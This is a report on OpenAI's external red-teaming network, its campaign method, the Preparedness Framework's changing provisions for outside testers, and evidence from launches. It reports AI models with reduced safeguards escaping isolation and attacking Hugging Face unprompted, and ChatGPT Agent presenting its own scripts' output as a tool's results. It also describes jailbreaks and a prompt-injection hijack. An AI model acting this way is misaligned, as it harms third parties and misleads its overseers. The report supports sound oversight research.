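# The OpenAI Red Teaming Network in the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's release decisions

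## The Red Teaming Network and how its testing works

Since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI has asked outside specialists to test its major models before release. This is a form of red teaming, which means structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or weak safeguards. In September 2023 the company set up a standing pool of these testers, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. If one of them finds something dangerous in an unreleased model, does anyone with power over the release have to act on it?

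OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, submitted to the US standards agency NIST in February 2024, says that red-team findings feed into safeguards, policies and evaluations, and "may help inform leadership decision-making on releasing certain features". This wording allows leaders to use a finding but does not require them to.

Those leaders work under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks from its models and deciding when it may develop or release them. OpenAI first published the framework three months after it announced the Network. The 2023 version made the Preparedness team responsible for evaluations and risk reports. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the framework lets the company's top leadership approve or reject its recommendations.

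### What members signed up for

In its open call, OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry, biology and cybersecurity to child safety, law, finance, anthropology and linguistics. It wanted people with proven expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for varied backgrounds, a wide geographic spread and fluency in more than one language. Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with language models.

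Most of those fields lie outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told NIST that the first version tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A lawyer or a child-safety specialist could therefore find a serious fault that none of the Framework's thresholds covered. OpenAI might well fix that fault under a different policy.

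OpenAI picks testers for each project based on fit, and it told applicants not to expect to test every new model. It also planned to bring new perspectives into later campaigns, so a member who found a flaw in one model might never learn whether the next one shared it. Members could commit as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI pays them for time spent on a project, but its call for applications didn't give a rate.

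Project work is covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and may stay confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their other research and discuss red-teaming practice with one another between projects. The call does not require OpenAI to respond to a finding, tell the member what became of it, or delay a launch while someone investigates.

OpenAI called the Network's work "a complement to externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". An auditor normally measures a company against a standard someone else wrote, but OpenAI itself decides which Network members test which model, and when. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that people use "red teaming" for many different methods and said it was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances".

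Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote in an early note on the page that it might reopen them "in the near future". The page still listed them as closed in November 2026, and there is no known record of a second round.

The Network continued to appear in OpenAI's public material for a while. Lama Ahmad, the policy researcher who led the company's red teaming, introduced it at OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems*, an online event in March 2024. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris AI summit that February, briefly mentions an "extensive Red Teaming Network". The latest mention found is in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from April of that year, where the company wrote that its red teaming efforts "leverage" the Network. Neither 2025 passage gives the number of members or the number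 who had tested anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European AI law, has a section on external experts that does not mention the Network.

### A campaign from start to finish

The most detailed account of the method is the company's own paper, *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It describes a "campaign" as a fixed-scope effort to test one model, system or issue.

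Testing begins with the choice of testers. OpenAI staff list their open questions about the model and the threats they have in mind, ideally as hypotheses about who might harm whom, and how. Internal teams set these first priorities because they have already seen early evaluation results and know what the developers expect of the model. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it wanted people who understood misleading pictures and biased depictions. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a post that accompanied the white paper, gives the scope for the o1 family of models. Testers tried jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), asked for help in planning real attacks, and examined scientific uses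 and the models' ability to do AI research.

Ahmad and colleagues cite the Network as a source of individual experts, alongside academic groups, specialist firms and public contests with prizes.

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will see. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model can do at its most dangerous and leaves the company time to respond, but later training can make the results obsolete. A version close to the finished product is better for finding gaps in the safeguards, but leaves little time before launch. Testers may see several versions during one campaign. OpenAI told NIST that it brings testers in as early as is reasonable so that their findings can still inform decisions.

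Testers also need instructions and a way to reach the model. The instructions can cover the model's known strengths and limits, the safeguards in place, the risks of most interest and the reporting format. Testers may explore freely or work within set domains and threat scenarios. The interface affects what they are likely to find. API access lets them run many prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side.

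For each finding, the outside tester typically records the prompt and the model's output, assigns a category, and uses their own judgment to rate the risk, perhaps as low, medium or high. The tester also writes notes explaining how they arrived at the rating.

OpenAI staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they either write a new one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They describe careful consideration of the results, but no procedure for testers to contest the company's interpretation.

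OpenAI can turn useful red-teaming findings into repeatable tests. Open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 exposed weaknesses around misinformation, sexual content and images of self-harm. For selected problems, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts similar to the testers' own. In DALL·E 3, a language model turns user requests into prompts for the image generator. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it sufficiently. OpenAI can rerun a test like this on later models quickly and at low cost, so a few hours of work by experts can shape safety checks for years, whether or not OpenAI delays the launch they were testing for.

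Red teaming has limits that affect release decisions. OpenAI told NIST that red teaming alone cannot establish how often a model will produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. It favours breadth over depth. The Preparedness Framework ties its safeguards to capability thresholds, and a few alarming transcripts seldom show on their own that a model has crossed one. Someone has to turn them into a measurement or weigh them as expert opinion. The results also become outdated as OpenAI updates its products, and testing more capable models requires more expertise, because a layperson cannot tell whether an advanced answer in virology is dangerous or just wrong.

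Besides listing technical limits, Ahmad and colleagues concluded that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". This is a notable concession from OpenAI's own staff, since it means that the duty to act on a danger found by red teaming has to come from outside the campaign.

### Other outside testers

Organisations working under separate agreements do much of the best-documented outside testing at OpenAI. OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* divides this third-party assessment into three forms.

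In an independent evaluation, an outside laboratory applies its own methods to a question about the model. METR, a research group, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete alone, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests practical virology knowledge. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave such groups early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the model's written reasoning.

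In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the experiments and outsiders examine how it ran and interpreted them. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, when it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. Few organisations have the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment. Reviewers instead recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI published which changes it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

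Expert probing is the form of testing closest to what a Network member might do. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology specialists worked through scenarios they had devised, using a "helpful-only" model that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, however harmful. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it describes as stress-testing particular safeguards and supplying data for new evaluations.

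OpenAI has not always classified testers this way. In the 2024 white paper, scientists who assessed o1's understanding of biological protocols counted as external red teamers, although their task looks much like what OpenAI called expert probing a year later. A description of the task therefore does not reliably show which programme a tester belonged to.

OpenAI's published figures do not settle the matter either. In its report under the G7 scheme, the company followed its paragraph on the Network with the example of GPT-4o, which was tested by more than 100 external red teamers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. It did not state how many were Network members. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI described the Network as including research institutions and civil society organisations, but a separate sentence listed METR and Apollo Research, which tests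 models for deception, as partners.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty focused on misuse and safety risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed in April, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat the model's safeguards on five biosafety questions. The company invited new applicants as well as "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", who may or may not overlap with the Network. A fix that followed work by METR or a bounty participant shows that outsiders can influence OpenAI, but crediting the Network requires a document that connects the finding to the Network or one of its members.

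### Who may publish, and who hears first

OpenAI's November 2025 post also included extracts from its contracts with assessors. Assessors sign NDAs and need OpenAI's written approval to publish; OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs and anything the assessor produces using them. A version of a model counts as non-public if it is not publicly available on the planned publication date. An early snapshot with weak safeguards can therefore remain confidential after the finished model is released, even though it is the version most likely to produce alarming results.

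Another, looser extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the generally available version, and it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. In its July 2025 answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI likewise said that evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish freely, but that results from the pre-release period need prior approval. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to include in a system card, the report it issues with a new model, and keeps the final say over the contents. For the o3 model, it said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks.

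Money appears to constrain third-party assessors less than their dependence on OpenAI for future access. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and no payment depends on the results. But OpenAI also decides who gets access to the next model, and an assessor with a critical report will know that.

These terms come from contracts with assessors, and the Network's agreements may differ in detail. Under both, a tester who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous can ordinarily tell only OpenAI before launch.

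OpenAI has recently offered some organisations more access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix findings before publication. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited their work. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

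Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week, unpaid project. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that the company uses only internally. But the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release, as OpenAI noted in its update for the Paris summit. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. OpenAI offered Network members no such route in its 2023 call.

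## What the Preparedness Framework says about outside testers

OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers many of the same topics. All three documents give outside testers a role, but none names the Red Teaming Network. The biggest change was in version 2, where OpenAI dropped a general promise of independent audits and kept outside testing as something it could arrange when it saw a need.

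| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Feeds the risk scorecard | One possible form of deep dive | One form of additional evidence |
| Outside checks on capability results | Evaluations "will be audited" | If OpenAI deems them warranted and they are feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" them |
| Outside checks on safeguards | Part of the same audits | If OpenAI deems them warranted and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" them |
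| Independent opinions for the SAG | No provision | The SAG "may opt" to get them | OpenAI "may solicit" them |
| Outside security audits | No provision | Regular, for models at High | External assessments, including SOC 2 audits (a common security standard) |

### From promised audits to testing on request

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) centres on a scorecard that rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk areas, both with and without safeguards. The Preparedness team had to keep the scorecard current, and OpenAI listed "community red-teaming" among the sources it would draw on. That phrase is broad enough to include the Network. Every month the team was to send a report, with any protective steps it proposed, to the SAG, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The team also had to look for catastrophic risks outside the four areas and argue for adding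 them, so a Network member in an unlisted field could at least in theory have contributed.

OpenAI also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations and the matching safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. Unlike red teamers, who look for dangers that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, these auditors would check whether OpenAI had reported those tests accurately. Still, an auditor reviewing the methods might well have asked what OpenAI had done with the red-team reports.

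OpenAI committed to audits but set no date for the first one. The SAG would decide how often audits took place, and the leadership or the board could request one. In two worked examples at the end of the document, an audit confirms that safeguards have reduced a risk before the company goes ahead, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Decisions about audits followed the usual process, in which the leadership had the final say unless the board overruled it.

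Version 2 starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Expert red teaming is one kind of "deep dive", slower work that checks the automated results. Deep dives may also include expert consultations, laboratory studies and evaluations by independent assessors. The SAG can ask for a deep dive when it needs more evidence, but the text does not require it to.

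OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with its releases, which were becoming more frequent because reasoning techniques could give models new abilities with less training. Testing by human experts is hard to repeat for every update. But automated tests only measure proxies for danger, and an expert may be the first to notice when a proxy is wrong. Outside testers can also help clear a model that scores above an indicative threshold, if a deep dive shows that it can't do the dangerous task in practice.

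Many updates fall outside Version 2, which applies only where a release has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and an existing Safeguards Report does not already address the risks. OpenAI thought most releases might need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing.

If OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper capability testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". It makes a similar commitment on stress-testing safeguards, particularly for models above High. Both commitments take effect only once OpenAI has decided that it needs the testing. The SAG "may opt" to hear from independent experts as well, and it then includes their opinions in its review. OpenAI adds that these people may not be AI experts and that their input is one part of the evidence.

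In version 2's log of 12 key changes, OpenAI recorded that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which the beta had listed with the audits as accountability measures. OpenAI did not record the loss of the audits there, or mention another promise from the beta's list, to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing new models. The audits were the only general commitment to independent checks, so dropping them was arguably a key change.

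Security is the exception, because version 2 requires third-party auditors to regularly validate OpenAI's security controls for models at High. These audits can show whether the company protects a model against theft and tampering, but not whether a biologist was right about what the model can do.

The Frontier Governance Framework is only slightly firmer. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including for the SAG. It also says that OpenAI does take into account evidence such as expert red teaming when it analyses whether a model has reached a threshold.

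The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while version 2 starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, although OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand. A tester's finding could therefore count under the newer framework but fall below the threshold in version 2. OpenAI wrote when it launched the newer framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and version 2 is still the document that explains how OpenAI decides on a release.

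### Who decides

Both versions leave the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, whom they call OpenAI Leadership. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. In the beta, OpenAI said it would consult the board on these appointments, but version 2 doesn't mention this.

For each release that version 2 covers, the SAG reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the automated results and any observations that should affect their interpretation. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report explains how severe harm could happen and what would prevent it. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. In both versions, OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and in the beta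 it called a pause the last resort, though potentially necessary.

Leadership then decides whether to go ahead and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also act without the SAG, and both versions include a note that the group cannot "filibuster". The threshold rules still apply in that case, so a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. But Leadership has the final say on whether the safeguards are adequate, unless the board steps in.

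The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under the beta, it would have received the monthly risk reports automatically. Version 2 drops the monthly report and makes the board's Safety and Security Committee responsible for oversight. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand information from Leadership.

Outside testers take no part in these decisions and have no right to learn the result. Under version 2, any employee can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports. Network members have neither option under the framework, even if they suspect that OpenAI has ignored a finding.

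### One finding under both versions

Suppose a biologist is testing an unreleased model that has no safeguards. She finds that it can help someone with basic laboratory training solve a problem that usually stops beginners from producing a known biological threat. She writes up the exchange, rates the risk as high and sends her report to OpenAI.

Under the beta, the Preparedness team must collect relevant red-teaming information, so her report should reach it, although OpenAI did not specify how. The team must then keep the scorecard accurate based on what it knows. Her description resembles the beta's definition of High, which includes help that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. But the team does not have to accept her rating, and it may doubt that the model could help with the other steps, since she has shown help with only one.

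If the team proposes a High rating, it must include the proposal in its monthly report, and it may ask for a fast-tracked review if the danger is urgent. The SAG must assess the case, and its chair must forward it to Leadership and share it with the board. Leadership may disagree with the rating. If it agrees, OpenAI cannot release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium.

Version 2 does not name a team to collect the biologist's report. Staff include it in the Capabilities Report, which goes to the SAG, only if they consider it a noteworthy observation that affects how to interpret the automated results. If the model scored below the indicative thresholds on the automated biology tests, the SAG may conclude that the model is not at High and recommend no further action, or it may recommend a deep dive, in which more experts could try to repeat what she found.

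Some of the wording in version 2 would help her. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so it can't dismiss her finding by saying that rival chatbots now give the same advice. The SAG considers rivals later, when it judges how much protection is enough. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That practice might also help the biologist, since a credible expert report makes it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

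Once OpenAI rates the model High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before releasing it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and Leadership may accept or reject its advice.

The biologist has a stronger claim on OpenAI's attention if she gets the same help from a finished version of the model, whose safeguards should have made it refuse. Version 2 commits OpenAI to check any reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected and to review whether they are sufficient. This is the closest the text comes to requiring OpenAI to respond to a tester. However, OpenAI decides what counts as reasonable evidence, and it does not have to delay a launch during the review. For problems found after release, the Frontier Governance Framework refers to an incident plan with procedures for assessing reports from outsiders,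 including those submitted through public forms.

### The changes of 2026

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and adding that the research leaders for the three tracked areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ on whether it still amounts to a team.

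Whichever account is right, OpenAI broke no rule in version 2, which never mentions the team. The arrangement might suit a biologist, whose report could go straight to the person in charge of biological risk. It seems less suited to a finding that spans several subjects, such as evidence that a model could hack into laboratory equipment. Constantin similarly wrote that no single team now held the whole picture.

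On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, partly because its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that should have isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

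The other reason was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

Some of those measures were already in force. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. New monitoring software raises an alarm when a model seems to have violated a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Neither version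 of the Preparedness Framework sets such a deadline for a warning from a human tester. OpenAI said only that it intended "to involve external organizations" in the revised approach, without naming any or explaining what they would do.

OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 6 December 2026. Its *Safety* news page for October and early November lists an updated Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards from training to deployment and does not replace the framework.

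Version 2 was therefore still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, the framework's highest danger rating. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. This was a forecast, so OpenAI did not break a binding promise by missing it. But two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had said that it needed to go beyond version 2's rules.

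The US government has meanwhile put pressure on companies to bring in auditors. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

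After meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Accord's signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If OpenAI meets the deadline, it will have outside safety auditors three years after it promised audits in the beta. Their work may be quite different from reproducing OpenAI's evaluations. Because the control standards are due only in January, the companies may also have to choose auditors before they know what standards those auditors will apply.

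## What outside testing changed at particular launches

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides how much weight to give outside findings. The best public evidence of how it decides is in the system cards and posts it publishes around each launch.

OpenAI can respond to a finding by turning it into a new evaluation or training data, strengthening a safeguard, changing the model's risk level, or changing whether and when it releases the model. New evaluations and better safeguards are ordinary engineering work and need not change a launch date. The SAG and OpenAI Leadership handle risk levels and release dates, so a finding that changes either is stronger evidence that outsiders influence the release decision.

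OpenAI wrote almost all of this record and chose which findings to include. It publishes a summary of each internal Safeguards Report, but not the SAG's full deliberations. A system card might omit a tester's warning that led the company to drop a feature before launch, or one that the SAG read and set aside. "None found" in the table therefore means that no document reviewed here credits outsiders with that effect.

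| Launch | Evaluations or data | Safeguards | Risk level | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | New evaluations, some synthetic data | Red-team data helped test them | None found | None found |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Changes to the fine-tuning study | None found | Possible, through the study | None found |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Red-team prompts became a test set | Fixes before and after release | Part of the evidence for High | None found |
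| GPT-5 (2025) | Jailbreaks became a test of the monitors | Fixes during a long collaboration | Part of the assessment | None found |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | None found | Fixes for reported jailbreaks | None found | Limited at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Advice on biology tests and thresholds | None found from the final round | Part of the evidence for Critical | Unclear |

### GPT-4o

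GPT-4o can listen and speak as well as read and write, which gave testers new kinds of failure to look for. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the model's risks. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published that August, reported more than 100.

The outside testers worked in four phases between early March and late June. Ten people tested an unfinished model, and then 30 tested a version with early safeguards. Two groups of 65 tested later candidate models, the second group using the iPhone app as a customer would.

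In one recording in the card, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI described such cases as rare. It trained the model to use only preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off the audio if the voice strays from them. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The card does not make clear whether the red teamer's recording prompted this safeguard or illustrates a problem OpenAI already knew about.

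The effect of outside testing on evaluations is much clearer. OpenAI wrote that red teamers' data "motivated the creation of several quantitative evaluations". It also used some of their findings to generate synthetic data and reused their material to check whether safeguards worked across different voices.

The released model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time, up from 83% for the early version. Its accuracy on questions about a speaker's sensitive traits, such as accent or intelligence, rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI attributes these gains to further training but does not estimate how much of that training followed from outside findings.

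OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four risk areas and borderline medium in persuasion, ratings that still allowed release. The SAG reviewed the evaluations, but the card does not connect the ratings to the red teamers' findings. Its account of the campaign refers to "external red teamers" and does not name the Network.

### gpt-oss

For gpt-oss, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's study of whether retraining could bring the model to High in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI gave them transcripts from its evaluations and details of the retraining method.

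OpenAI wrote in a November 2025 post that feedback from "third party assessors" changed the final retraining process and exposed "decision-relevant gaps", which the company then addressed. The post does not specify the changes or mention the Network.

Here outside testing affected an evaluation, but that effect may have mattered more than most because OpenAI can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can train away the safeguards. If the study had underestimated the danger, the mistake would have been very hard to correct after release.

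### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how several groups of outside experts contributed to that assessment.

Eight SecureBio staff tested a helpful-only version. They found it about as capable as the earlier o3 model on tasks that needed little research, but better at combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

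When the agent could not install a protein-design tool during the tests, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Partway through the testing, it also apparently began answering after a single short reasoning step, which pulled some of its scores below o3's.

Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, tried to get the model to help them design new biological threats. They rated none of their exchanges as Critical. It summarised published work well but added little to existing resources.

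OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience a great deal, but it made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The card gives the experts' professional backgrounds, which would fit the Network's open call, but its account of their work does not mention whether they were members.

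The expert evidence was mixed. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It followed the SAG's recommendation to rate the agent High as a precaution, because the agent performed slightly better than earlier models that were already close to the threshold. The outside findings were part of the assessment, but the SAG might well have recommended the same rating without them.

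Experts had a clearer effect on the safeguards. The High threshold covers only help for novices, but biosecurity experts working with OpenAI on its threat model identified a second danger, that the agent could help people who were already experts to create, modify and deploy known threats. OpenAI says it mitigated this risk too before launch.

Red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety supplied difficult prompts, which OpenAI used to test the model's own training. The agent responded safely to 88% of them, compared with 78% for the earlier o4-mini. OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to catch the rest.

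VentureBeat reported that 16 attempts to extract biological information exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and that the company's response to the red team "redefined entire segments" of the agent's architecture. OpenAI makes the more modest claim that human red teaming informed its defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It withholds the details so as not to help attackers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, but warned that the agent relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

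Testing by two government institutes led to the best-documented fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. The institute received prototypes, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal policies, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so that testers could continue.

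UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI corrected settings that had let malicious content through without triggering moderation, and retrained some classifiers. It used the institute's universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden requests, to measure whether its monitors were improving. By the end, finding such an attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger.

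This work covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and continued through their releases in July and August. OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration not tied to one launch. OpenAI does not date each fix, so some may have come after release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red teaming on the released system. It found two security flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

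OpenAI wrote that CAISI had at first thought the flaws could not be exploited. CyberScoop instead attributes that misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, which would mean OpenAI initially dismissed the flaws that made the attack possible.

Independent evaluators also tested GPT-5's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking ability. OpenAI says its overall assessment for deployment also included the experts' probing of GPT-5 in biology. OpenAI's November 2025 post gives no scores and does not name the Network, so how the experts affected the assessment is hard to tell.

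### GPT-5.6

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. This shows that someone outside the company can change who gets a model and when. It is weak evidence about red teaming, though, because a government can pressure a company in ways an individual tester cannot.

Testing continued during the limited preview. OpenAI said that "expert humans and external testers" looked for gaps, and that it reproduced each reported jailbreak, added a fix and tested again. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Outside testers' reports could clearly lead to changes in the safeguards under this process, but OpenAI's summary does not separate what they found from what its own staff and software found.

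SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. OpenAI released Sol despite the low refusal rate. However, SecureBio noted that responses that fall short of a refusal vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

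OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity because, it said, the model could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Its successor could carry out such attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations from the previous few days "in addition to expert assessments" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

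OpenAI did not name these experts. If they came from outside the company, this would be a rare documented case of outsiders helping to slow a model's development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, lists "expert-led assessments" by OpenAI's own security staff and by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. The card does not specify whether these were the assessments behind the August announcement.

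OpenAI's staff told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it no expert guidance. It found previously unknown flaws in both. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

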